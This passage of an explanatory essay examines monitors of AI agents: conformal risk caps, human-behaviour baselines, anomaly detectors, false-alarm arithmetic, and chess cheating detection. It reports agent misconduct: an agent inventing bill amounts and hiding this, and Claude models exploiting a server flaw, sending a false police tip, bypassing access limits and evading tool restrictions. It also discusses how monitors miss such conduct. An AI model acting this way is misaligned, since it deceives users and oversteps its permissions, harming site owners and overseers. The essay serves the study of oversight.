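With Taylor's bound, the developer must choose $q$. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a risk tolerance, such as a violation rate of at most 5%, and calculates the cap from data.

The developer first runs a safe policy and records each action and whether it violated the constraint. The developer then trains an improved policy by any method. For a candidate cap $\beta$, the program lowers any probability that exceeds $\beta$ times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. With the amber light from earlier and a cap of 10, this gives:

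| | Safe policy (people) | Improved policy | After the cap | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Coast | 9% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Accelerate | 1% | 30% | 10% | 12.5% |

Rescaling raises the final ratio for accelerating to 12.5, above the cap of 10. In general, the final ratio can reach $\beta/\psi$, where $\psi$ is the sum of the capped probabilities, here 0.8.

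Rescaling can push the ratio far above the cap. Suppose the improved policy has a 99.9% chance of taking an action that the safe policy takes once in a million times. Capping the ratio at 10 cuts the improved policy's chance to one in 100,000, but all other actions together have only a 0.1% chance. After rescaling, the chance of the capped action is about 1%, nearly 10,000 times the safe policy's. If the program used the leftover probability to sample from the safe policy instead of rescaling, the ratio could never exceed 11.

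Prinster and colleagues allow for this by estimating the risk of the rescaled policy. Each record gets a weight $w_i$, which is the rescaled policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the safe policy's. A recorded acceleration counts 12.5 times here, and a recorded braking 0.83 times. The weighted share of violations then estimates how often the new policy would violate the constraint, although nobody has run it yet. As a precaution, the calculation includes an imaginary extra record with the worst possible loss $B$ and the largest weight:

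$$\text{estimated risk}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the recorded loss, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the records cover 1,000 amber lights and accelerating is the only violation, the estimated risk with a cap of 10 is 13.6%. For a tolerance of 5%, the loosest acceptable cap is about 3.3, and the agent accelerates at 4.5% of lights. With only 100 recorded lights, the extra record has more weight, so the cap falls to about 1.8 and the agent accelerates at 2.5% of lights.

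The program tries caps from tightest to loosest and stops at the first one that fails. (At the amber light, any cap below 0.67 returns the safe policy.) If it chose the most promising of all the caps that seemed safe, it would tend to favour those whose risk the data underestimated by chance.

Once the agent is in use, the program enforces the cap by rejection sampling. The improved policy proposes an action, and the program accepts it with probability

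$$\min\left(1,\ \beta\,\frac{\text{safe policy's probability}}{\text{improved policy's probability}}\right)$$

With a cap of 3.3, the program always accepts braking and coasting but accepts accelerating only 11% of the time. After a rejection, the policy proposes again. This check happens at runtime, before the agent acts, and a monitor could treat frequent rejections as a warning. The check can be slow when the policies barely overlap: the one-in-a-million example would need nearly 1,000 proposals for each accepted action. The program can draw proposals from the safe policy instead when that is more efficient.

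The theorem doesn't quite guarantee the chosen tolerance $\alpha$. It limits the average loss to

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record replaces another. With a tolerance of 5% and an $\varepsilon$ of 2%, the limit is 6.9%. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute after several rounds of improvement, so in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

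### Tests without a human reference

Prinster and colleagues' first experiment tests the calibration but not the cap on the likelihood ratio. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions from a collection of about 4,900, and a program removed claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold that their method chose. For every target from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims among those left was no higher than the target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two other methods, and often many more.

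In the second experiment, which used the cap, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm movements, aircraft-wing noise and medical spending. It favoured records for which its predictions were uncertain. These were often unusual records, which the researchers had made likely to violate an artificial constraint. The cap kept violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without the cap, but the researchers had given the records that violated the constraint noisier labels, so avoiding them could reduce error.

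In the third experiment, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols that stood in for biological molecules. Some neighbouring pairs of symbols were forbidden, much as some proteins can't be made in a laboratory. Without the cap, over 80% of the designs soon broke these rules. With tolerances above 60%, the capped model found slightly better designs than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Prinster and colleagues call this moderate risk control, which is reasonable when a violation results only in a failed design. But the result doesn't show that a tolerance suitable for preventing crashes would also improve performance.

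A fourth test compared the capped search with a standard method for finding good solutions under an unknown constraint. With a tolerance of 40%, the capped search stayed well below the limit and found solutions that were about as good or better. The standard search exceeded the limit at all three settings tested.

### Which conditions hold for people

Conformal Policy Control requires a safe policy, a measurable loss, the probabilities that both the safe policy and the new policy assign to actions, and a stable environment. Human behaviour can often serve as the safe policy, because Prinster and colleagues accept any starting policy whose risk the developer will tolerate. For driving, the developer can check that risk against crash statistics. For a new task, someone would have to measure how often people cause harm.

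The need for a measurable loss is more restrictive. Someone has to define a violation and check every record for it, which removes the main attraction of comparing an agent with people. Showing that a harm is rare also takes a vast number of records. Even if none of $n$ records contains a violation, the imaginary extra record keeps the estimated risk at roughly $r/(n+r)$, where $r$ is the largest final ratio. To allow a ratio of 10 and show a risk below one in a million, a developer would need about 10 million runs without a violation. A quantilizer's cost bound doesn't require these records, but the developer has to know or assume the average cost of people's actions.

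Human demonstrations fail the condition about probabilities, because the developer has to estimate those probabilities with a model. In the earlier example, the person never switches off a safety alarm, but the model gives switching it off a probability of 0.5%. Suppose the improved policy would switch it off half the time, and the developer calibrates on 10,000 records of people. With a cap of 10, the agent still has a 9% chance of switching off the alarm after rescaling, but the estimated risk is only 0.2% because the human records contain no violations to reweight.

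The developer could avoid this by using the model as the safe policy and recording what it does. The model's probabilities are known exactly, and in 10,000 runs it would switch off the alarm about 50 times, which would raise the estimated risk to about 9%. Prinster and colleagues did this in their molecule experiment, using a trained language model as the safe policy. But the model then has to be safe enough, and models trained by imitation often aren't, as the collisions of the driving model SMART showed. The developer also needs somewhere to run the model where its mistakes do no harm, such as a simulator.

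The environment is stable if the new policy encounters the same mix of situations as the safe one did. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. If roadworks make up 10% of scenes, a car could violate the constraint in half of them, and nowhere else, while staying within a 5% tolerance. If roadworks later become more common, the developer has to recalibrate.

An agent can also change the mix through its own actions, as the car that stopped on the ramp did. Treating a whole run as one action solves this in principle, but it makes the weights unreliable. Suppose an agent departs from the safe policy by 0.005 nats per step over 1,000 steps. If the logarithm of the whole-run ratio follows a bell curve, the weights vary so much that about 22,000 recorded runs give as much information as one run of the new agent. A tight cap on the departure over the whole run limits this variation, but it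 leaves the agent very little room to improve on the safe policy.

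## Can human behaviour serve as the baseline for software agents?

To calibrate an alarm on human behaviour, a developer needs recordings of people doing the agent's job. For driving, the content of those recordings is fairly clear, because human drivers and automated cars use the same roads and controls. Software agents, which use a language model to write code, browse the web or handle email, often do a person's job by different means. If an alarm compares individual actions, a competent and harmless agent can look so unlike an office worker that the alarm would go off constantly. The agent looks much like a person when only the broad steps of the task are compared, but so do some agents that are doing something wrong. Researchers' monitors for these agents mostly use other baselines.

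### Whose behaviour would the baseline be?

The huge public record of programmers' code changes is an obvious source of human behaviour to compare a coding agent against, but it leaves out the searches, commands and failed attempts that led to those changes. An agent that deletes a database or reads a password file would do so during these unrecorded steps. Recordings of whole working sessions would be better, but they are much scarcer and wouldn't settle every case. For example, programmers look through a project's version history all the time, which may be partly why an AI judge excused the coding agents that copied the official fix from it.

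Recordings of people browsing consist of clicks, scrolling and typing, whereas an agent may fetch a page with a single command. A reference policy trained on those recordings could not assign that command a meaningful probability. For email, normal behaviour depends on the account. Two hundred near-identical messages in an hour would be routine for a newsletter but alarming from a doctor's personal address. A developer would therefore need a reference policy for each role, or even each person, and there is much less data for one person than for people in general.

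The way people work is also changing. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 professionals at work and let them use any software they liked. AI tools appeared in 24.5% of the recordings. Two people working without AI shared 84.0% of their steps on average. People who used AI for particular steps still shared 76.8% of their steps with those working without it, but people who handed the whole task to AI shared only 40.3%. Including recordings of AI-assisted work therefore makes the baseline partly AI behaviour, but the baseline will go out of date if developers leave them out.

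### How far harmless agents differ from people

Wang, Shao and colleagues gave each of 16 tasks to three of the professionals and to four agents. The tasks included checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's web page. A language model grouped the recorded actions into steps, each with a goal such as "clean the data". In a separate call, a model matched the agents' steps to the professionals', and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

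Agents and people shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. This is nearly as high as the figure for two people working without AI. The similarity disappeared one level further down. The agents used programs 93.8% of the time, even for design work, where people mostly used visual tools. At this finer level, the agents matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who didn't. The agents also averaged 34 actions per task against 981 for people, and on tasks that both completed, they took 88.3% less time. A monitor that took speed into account would probably flag every run. (These were agents from 2025, and they succeeded much less often than the people did.)

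An agent can't reasonably be expected to resemble people more than people resemble each other, so the useful comparison is between the distance from agents to people and the distance from one person to another. *COGENT* (2026) makes this comparison in testing simulated computer users, over 172 agent runs. Two other studies from 2026 give figures for ordinary agents.

In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared eight sighted people, eight blind people and an agent on 30 desktop tasks. The agent worked either normally or through a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud for blind users. The researchers labelled each run at several levels, from mouse and keyboard operations, through methods such as "search" or "edit", to goals. Their main similarity score, out of 100, compares how often sequences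 of one to three labels occur in two runs.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that run in a text terminal. Six people and an agent did 84 tasks using only the keyboard, and the researchers measured how similar their key sequences were.

The scales in this table differ between studies, so only the numbers within a row are comparable:

| What the researchers compared | Agent and person | Two people |
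|---|---|---|
| Office work: steps of the task | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Desktop: mouse and keyboard operations | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Desktop: methods | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Desktop: goals | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Terminal: exact keys | 34.1 | 28.6 |
| Terminal: types of key | 60.1 | 62.7 |

The desktop rows cover sighted people and the agent running without a screen reader. The agent scored low on operations because of differences such as double-clicking more and never dragging, which are hardly dangerous. In the terminal, where the agent had to use the same keys as people, its runs were about as similar to human runs as human runs were to each other.

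Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested how well a program could identify which of the 16 people or two versions of the agent had produced a run. Using labels for what each action did, such as typing or selecting, the program correctly identified the agent's runs 83.3% of the time. Using labels for methods, it did so 20.0% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A fine-grained comparison with people is therefore good at detecting that a run came from an agent, but anyone monitoring an agent already knows this, and it doesn't help separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

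Divergence from human demonstrations can also be high for ordinary human behaviour. Pointing and clicking made up 58% of the sighted participants' actions, while the blind participants used only the keyboard. A reference policy trained on sighted people would therefore assign very high surprise to a blind person's ordinary work. At the level of methods, however, participants were almost as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own.

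### What the broader view leaves out

Comparing agents with people at the level of steps or methods would raise few alarms about harmless agents, but a description at this level can also leave out misbehaviour.

One agent studied by Wang, Shao and colleagues had to copy amounts from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its written reasoning. The researchers found that the automatic labels for such steps often just restated the instruction, for example as "extracting data from the receipts". With that label, the step matches what a person would do.

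A finer comparison wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose 2% of office workers would use a script to add up the bills. An agent that does so correctly would have a surprise of 3.9 nats for that choice. An agent that types invented amounts into the right cells could score close to zero, because people type plausible amounts there too. To detect the invented amounts, a monitor would have to check them against the bills, which doesn't require any data on human behaviour.

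Agents' omissions might be a more useful difference from people. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that agents often left out things people did along the way, such as looking for help, correcting mistakes and closing extra windows. A person who couldn't read a bill would probably ask someone. But surprise is bad at detecting omissions, because at any given moment most people aren't asking for help either. A monitor would need to identify the moments when people usually do.

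The agent's own past runs are a tighter baseline than human behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' tests, two runs of the agent on the same task scored between 74 and 86 for similarity, depending on the measure, well above any pair involving a person. A change hidden by the variation between people could therefore stand out against the agent's earlier runs. But if an agent has always made up numbers when it can't read a bill, comparing it with its past runs won't flag that behaviour. An update to the underlying model could also change harmless habits and set off alarms until the developer has collected new runs.

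### Learning which plans fit which tasks

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares an agent's plan with the task it was given. The training data were 5,752 good plans from two agent benchmarks, including lists of short instructions for jobs in banking or telecoms and sequences of calls to software tools. The baseline is therefore a set of approved agent plans rather than recordings of people at work.

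The monitor turns the task and the plan into two lists of 128 numbers each. Training pulls a task towards its own plan and pushes it away from plans for other tasks. If $d$ is the distance between two lists, the penalty for each comparison is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ d(\text{task},\text{own plan})-d(\text{task},\text{other plan})+1\bigr)$$

This is zero once the right plan is closer than the wrong one by at least 1. The monitor also learns to reconstruct all the steps of a plan from its list of numbers. It does this badly when the steps are in an order it hasn't seen, so a high reconstruction error suggests an incoherent plan. Training with both parts gave clearly better results than with either alone.

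Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good plans to create bad ones for choosing the threshold and for testing. The monitor caught 91% of the altered plans, and 94% of its alarms were correct. Advani doesn't give a false positive rate, but the numbers of good and bad plans in the test imply about 9% for the lists of instructions and 4% for the tool calls. One check takes 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with more than half a second for the language models Advani tested as judges. The best of these, Gemini Flash 1.5, was slightly more accurate than the monitor.

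The monitor detected 86% of the cases in an outside collection of security failures and 92% in another of failures in groups of agents. Neither collection contains normal runs, so the false alarm rate can't be calculated, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Some detections might also be due to an unfamiliar format rather than the failure itself.

The test plans contain few clear dangers. In one, an agent changing a customer's phone contract also searches for new apps to download. In another, an agent looking up music charts closes the music app halfway through. A monitor that catches these can detect steps that don't belong, which is useful but different from detecting harmful ones.

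### Training on damaged expert runs

*TrajAD* uses a collection of correct runs covering maths, reasoning, programming, web navigation and household robots. Its name for them is expert demonstrations, though "expert" here refers to the quality of the runs and doesn't mean that a person produced them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, changed one step in each run and had a language model continue from there as if the change were real. They made three kinds of changes:

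- mistakes in reasoning or in the use of a tool
- pointless repetitions and detours
- carrying on when the task was impossible or already finished

This produced 31,742 damaged runs, which the researchers paired with the originals. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to label each run as normal or anomalous and to identify the first bad step.

The trained model caught 82.5% of the anomalies, and 82.9% of its alarms were correct (its precision). Liu and colleagues give no false positive rate, but it is about 17% if the test set was evenly balanced and these figures describe its damaged half. Without the extra training, the same model caught 69.0% of the anomalies. It identified the bad step and explained it correctly only 5.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% after training.

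The skill partly carried over to new kinds of tasks. A version trained without any household tasks detected anomalies in those tasks nearly as well as the full version, but it was worse at finding the bad step.

A rate of 17% would be high for a monitor that runs on every task. Liu and colleagues intend theirs to check each run repeatedly, so the share of good runs with at least one false alarm could be even higher. After an alarm, their system goes back to the step before the suspected error and tries again. This does little harm when the alarm is false, provided the agent hasn't already sent an email or made a payment.

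About a third of the anomalies are just inefficient. In one, a household robot cleans a plate, then switches the tap on and off again before putting the plate away. So the system measures competence more than danger. It also needs examples of failure in its training data.

### Predicting danger from the agent's own past

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. An expert first chooses a few true-or-false conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.

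The program then counts how often the robot moved from each state to each other state. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 times the next state had the stove on, so the estimated probability is 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. With few recordings, a possible move may never have occurred, so the household version adds one imaginary occurrence of each:

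$$P(s'\mid s)=\frac{n(s,s')+1}{n(s)+k}$$

Here $n(s,s')$ is the number of recorded moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ is the total number of recorded moves from $s$, and $k$ is the number of moves possible from $s$. The monitor uses this model to calculate the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states, and it intervenes if the probability is below a threshold.

ProbGuard doesn't really measure departure from usual behaviour. A robot that regularly leaves the stove on would look normal compared with its own past, but ProbGuard would flag it because that past shows what leaving the stove on leads to. It would also ignore an odd but harmless habit, as long as the habit didn't change any of the chosen facts. The drawback is that someone must say in advance what is unsafe.

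Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on a driving program in simulation, with 30 recorded runs per scenario. The method gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, none of the safe test runs caused a false alarm, but the warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds and was under a second in three of the seven scenarios. At 0.5, the false positive rate was 75%. A threshold of 0.7 produced the longest warning in the study, 38.66 seconds, but the false positive rate was 100%.

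For a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, they report the share of unsafe runs and the share of completed tasks. The last two columns show how far each fell compared with the robot without a monitor:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | | |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
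| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give no false positive rate for the robot. But the two figures without a monitor add up to 100%, which suggests that every run was either unsafe or completed. If so, the last column for the "stop" rows is roughly the false positive rate, and the column before it is the true positive rate. Stopping runs at random would reduce unsafe and completed runs by the same percentage. The monitor does better than that, but not by a wide margin.

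Warning the robot worked much better than stopping it. The monitor adds the safety rule, the current state and the reason for concern to the robot's instructions, and the robot then selects its next action. A false alarm usually leads to some extra reasoning instead of ending the task. This approach only makes sense for an agent that is disposed to follow the rule, or at least does so when reminded.

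Thirty runs are also too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the driving model would need 185 to 1,016 runs to keep the error in the predicted probability within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. A stronger guarantee for the household model would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

### A commercial service

Google sells a monitoring service for agents that companies build with its tools and run on its cloud. Its *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes the service's three layers. Simple statistical models first pick out unusual sessions from the logs. A reasoning stage then examines those sessions, decides whether they are a threat and writes an explanation. The third layer looks closely at individual tool calls, including their settings and history.

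Unusual behaviour therefore only triggers a closer look at a session, much as distance from the demonstrations did in Rolland and colleagues' robot monitor. The verdict depends on a list of threats that includes misuse of tools, abuse of access rights, endless loops, excessive use of computing power and agents abandoning their assigned role. The documentation mentions "baseline traffic" but no comparison with people doing the same work, and it gives no detection or false positive rates.

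The service reads logs separately from the agent's work to avoid slowing the agent down. Google Cloud calls this near real-time. It is fast enough to limit a long-running problem, but an agent can send a message or delete a file before anyone sees the alarm. Companies have to apply for access and switch the service on for each agent.

### Four kinds of incident on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) offers a rough check on all this, because it describes what Claude models did on other people's websites. It sorts the actions into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some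 of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and left out some details to protect the organisations.

In one of the form cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to a local police department. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

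Anthropic's categories describe what was wrong with the actions, not how unusual they were, so they don't show that a comparison with human behaviour would have caught them. One can still reason about whether it probably would have.

Running commands through a flaw in someone else's server is the best candidate for an action this signal would flag. Hardly any ordinary web user does this, so the surprise should be high when measured against their demonstrations. But security testers would be the natural reference for an agent doing a security test, and measured against theirs, the surprise could be quite low.

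The police tip is close to the opposite. The form exists to collect this kind of message, and some real witnesses prefer to stay anonymous. The tip was wrong because Claude hadn't seen anything, which can't be detected from the wording. If nobody had asked for a tip, a monitor that compared the action with the task might have done better.

Getting around a fee falls somewhere in between, since people do it too. There is hardly any human baseline for using link shorteners to evade the limits of a page-fetching tool, because people shorten links to share them and don't have such a tool. Comparing Claude with its own earlier runs might have revealed the trick the first time, but would have been less likely to once the trick was common in those runs.

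Anthropic's response to the incidents didn't rely on detecting unusual behaviour. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The monitors in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* look for specific kinds of behaviour. One classifier watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a model that was supposed to have web access sent a false tip through a public form, the action would match none of those descriptions.

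## How many of the alarms would be false?

If the danger is rare, nearly all alarms would be false at the error rates of most current monitors. In the test of the surgical robot's wrist-camera monitor, 306 of 308 alarms were real, but four in five test runs were failures. If the same monitor watched a robot that fails once in 100 runs, only about 28% of its alarms would be real.

### From error rates to real alarms

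Let $b$ be the base rate, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ cases, the monitor correctly flags $NbT$ and wrongly flags $N(1-b)F$. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

$$\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}$$

Rolland and colleagues built a robot monitor that caught 85.8% of failure images and wrongly flagged 25.2% of the others. Suppose it checks 10,000 images and 1% of them show a failure. It would flag 86 of the 100 failure images and 2,495 of the 9,900 others, so about 96.7% of its alarms would be false.

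The table gives the share of real alarms for this monitor and for the surgical one:

| Share of cases that are failures | 85.8% caught, 25.2% false positives | 95.6% caught, 2.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 97% |
| 10% | 27% | 81% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by $T/F$, which is 3.4 for the first monitor and 38 for the second. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds start at 999 to 1 against, so $T/F$ must be at least 999 for at least half the alarms to be real. The first monitor catches 85.8% of failures, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 25.2% to about 0.09%, nearly 300 times lower. Catching every failure would raise that limit only to about 0.1%, so when danger is rare, an engineer gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few failures.

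The first monitor does provide some information. At a base rate of 1%, an image it doesn't flag has only a 0.19% chance of showing a failure.

### Two intrusions in a million records

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 20 in a million.

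If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would be real. If it caught every intrusion but flagged one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would put up with. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose trust in a device by the time half its alarms are false. This loss of trust also helps attackers. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

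Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some systems came close to the requirement, including one that looked for signs of known attacks, but systems of that type caught far fewer attacks they hadn't seen before. The same trade-off makes comparison with people attractive. The evidence on anomaly detectors was thin because it came from a single 1993 study of two fairly simple programs.

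### A small rate, many times over

A false positive rate of 5% per run means 50 false alarms in 1,000 good runs. If there is also one dangerous run and the monitor catches it, only one of the 51 alarms is real.

Thresholds for single steps do worse, because the chances of a false alarm add up over a long run. To limit false alarms to 5% of runs with 1,000 independent steps, the chance per step has to be about one in 20,000. In practice, neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so false alarms come in bursts and affect fewer runs. Engineers have to test whole runs to find out how many.

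A car that checks its driving ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. To average one false alarm per 100 hours, it could raise a false alarm on only one check in 3.6 million.

### Variation, drift and skill

This arithmetic applies to any monitor, but one that compares an agent with people also raises false alarms for reasons specific to that comparison. To see their effect, suppose the scores of one operator's good runs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The engineer sets the threshold at 1.64, which 5% of these runs exceed. Suppose also that the scores of dangerous runs have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, so the monitor catches 91% of them.

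Competent operators can differ in style. If an agent works in the style of a second, equally competent operator whose scores average 1, the monitor flags 26% of its good runs. Adding the second operator's runs to the calibration data raises the threshold to 2.34 and brings the average false positive rate back to 5%, but the rate is 1% for the first style and 9% for the second. The monitor also now catches only 75% of dangerous runs. Rolland and colleagues warn that their monitor can flag harmless variations if the demonstrations aren't diverse enough.

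Changes in conditions, such as new lighting or a worn gripper, might raise the score of every good run by 0.5. That would increase the false positive rate from 5% to 13%, and the guarantee from conformal prediction would no longer hold. Changes that lower the scores are harder to notice, because the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more failures.

Agents may also find better methods than people use. If an agent's good runs average 2 for this reason, 64% of them would set off the alarm. More human data doesn't help, and could make the problem worse by lowering the probability that the reference policy gives to the agent's actions. AlphaGo's Move 37 and the imaginary collision-free driver that ranked 35th of 36 for realism are examples of this problem. The engineer can recalibrate on the agent's own good runs, which moves the threshold to 3.64 and brings the false alarm rate back to 5%.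 But the monitor then catches only 26% of dangerous runs, because they are hardly further from human behaviour than the agent's good runs are.

### Thirty-nine to sixty-one matches in a hundred

Chess officials have used a model of human players for years and have had to decide how large a departure from it justifies an accusation. In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), Kenneth Regan says that ordinary phone software can now beat any human player. Regan is a computer scientist and chess master whose method for detecting cheating is the only one approved by FIDE, the International Chess Federation.

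In chess, playing far above human level is suspicious because a person who does so is probably getting help. The same inference doesn't work for an AI agent, which may simply be as capable as its developers hoped.

A strong chess program, or engine, first assigns a value to every legal move. The player's rating, a number based on past results, then determines a few parameters. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth) used two: sensitivity to differences in value between moves, and consistency. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) adds a third, related to depth of thinking. The model uses the values and parameters to calculate how likely a player of that rating is to choose each move. Regan fitted the model to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar ratings.

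Adding up the probabilities over many positions gives the number of times the player should choose the engine's favourite move. The score is

$$z=\frac{\text{actual matches}-\text{expected matches}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A player rated near 2100, just below master level, should match the engine on about 50 moves in 100, with a standard deviation of about 5. Matching 65 gives a $z$ of 3, which an honest player reaches about once in 750 times. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives an expected number of 39 for a player rated 1400 and 61 for one rated 2800. The official score combines this count with two other tests, one of which measures how much value the player's moves lose.

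Regan's $z$ rises only when someone plays more like an engine, so a player who makes bizarre blunders would have a high surprise but a low $z$. Regan can aim the score this way because this kind of cheating has a known pattern, but a monitor meant to catch unforeseen dangers can't be aimed in advance. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) discusses a closer equivalent to such a monitor, a detector that looks for systematic departures from models trained to predict human moves, including models of individual players.

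The score must also account for the position. In 2006, an accuser pointed out how often world champion Vladimir Kramnik's moves matched an engine's. ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating* explains that Regan confirmed the matches but found that many of the moves were more or less forced. Without those moves, the match rate was normal. Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, that Hans Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of moves in one game, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Magnus Carlsen's class usually does. But the game was easy to play, and the model had projected 69%.

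### Where chess sets the threshold

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) presume cheating if $z$ is above 5.00 in a game played in person, or above 4.25 online, and the accused player then has to rebut the presumption. An honest player would exceed 5.00 by chance about once in 3.5 million times, and 4.25 about once in 100,000. A lower score can't support a case on its own, but a $z$ of 2.50 or more can back up other evidence.

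The reason for such high thresholds is the base rate. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, compared with one in 50 to 200 online. Suppose a player gets a $z$ of 3.54, which happens by chance once in 5,000 times. Online, the odds are between about 25 and 100 to 1 that the player cheated. In person, they are even at best. (This assumes that every cheat would score that high, so the true odds are somewhat lower.)

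At a $z$ of 2.50, other evidence is clearly necessary. About one honest result in 160 is that high, and Regan estimates that FIDE prize events produce nearly 100,000 individual results a year. That makes roughly 620 honest results flagged each year, against 10 to 20 cheats, so at most about 3% of these flags would be real. Evidence such as a hidden phone raises the odds that a flag is real because it doesn't depend on the moves.

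Extreme scores from the quick screening version of the test are less reliable than the bell curve suggests. In 2023, Regan's screening put a player rated in the 1400s five standard deviations above expectation, though the player scored only 4 points out of 9. At 100,000 results a year, the bell curve predicts one such result every 35 years. The screening test uses broad averages and doesn't measure how hard each position was, which may partly explain the discrepancy.

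Strict thresholds also miss some cheaters. The Los Angeles Times notes that a top player might need help with only a move or two at a critical moment. If someone copies the engine on six moves out of 100 and would have found half of them anyway, $z$ rises by only 0.6. The method has still helped in real cases. According to TIME, the grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed in 2019 after officials confronted him with Regan's data.

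### When the ratings froze

During the pandemic, official ratings hardly changed for 15 months because so few in-person tournaments took place, while many young players kept improving. Regan, in *Pandemic Lag* (2021), warned that using the old ratings would bias the tests towards false positives. The rough correction added 15 rating points for each month since April 2020, or 25 for the youngest players, and less for stronger players.

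Before the 2021 US junior women's championship, this correction raised the ten players' average rating from 2101 to 2300. Their moves in the tournament corresponded to a rating of 2337, give or take about 80, so the correction removed most of the error. The gap between rating and strength could be much larger for individual players. In *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), Regan estimated the strength of Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player rated 1845, at 2398, and hoped the estimate would dispel "some visible whispers of suspicion".

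If the expected number of engine matches rises steadily with rating, a gap of 553 points adds about nine matches per 100 moves. That raises an honest player's $z$ by 1.7 over 100 moves and by 3.0 over 300. More data reduces random error but makes an outdated baseline look like stronger evidence of cheating. The same would happen with a monitor that adds up an agent's departures over a long run.

FIDE rejects complaints based only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating. It also punishes some public accusations. In July 2026, FIDE announced that its ethics commission had banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for several violations, including unjustified public accusations of cheating. The commission didn't rule on whether his statistical method was sound, partly because he hadn't fully disclosed it. But it found that linking named players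 with unverified suspicions had exposed them to unjustified harm.

### Checking the alarms again

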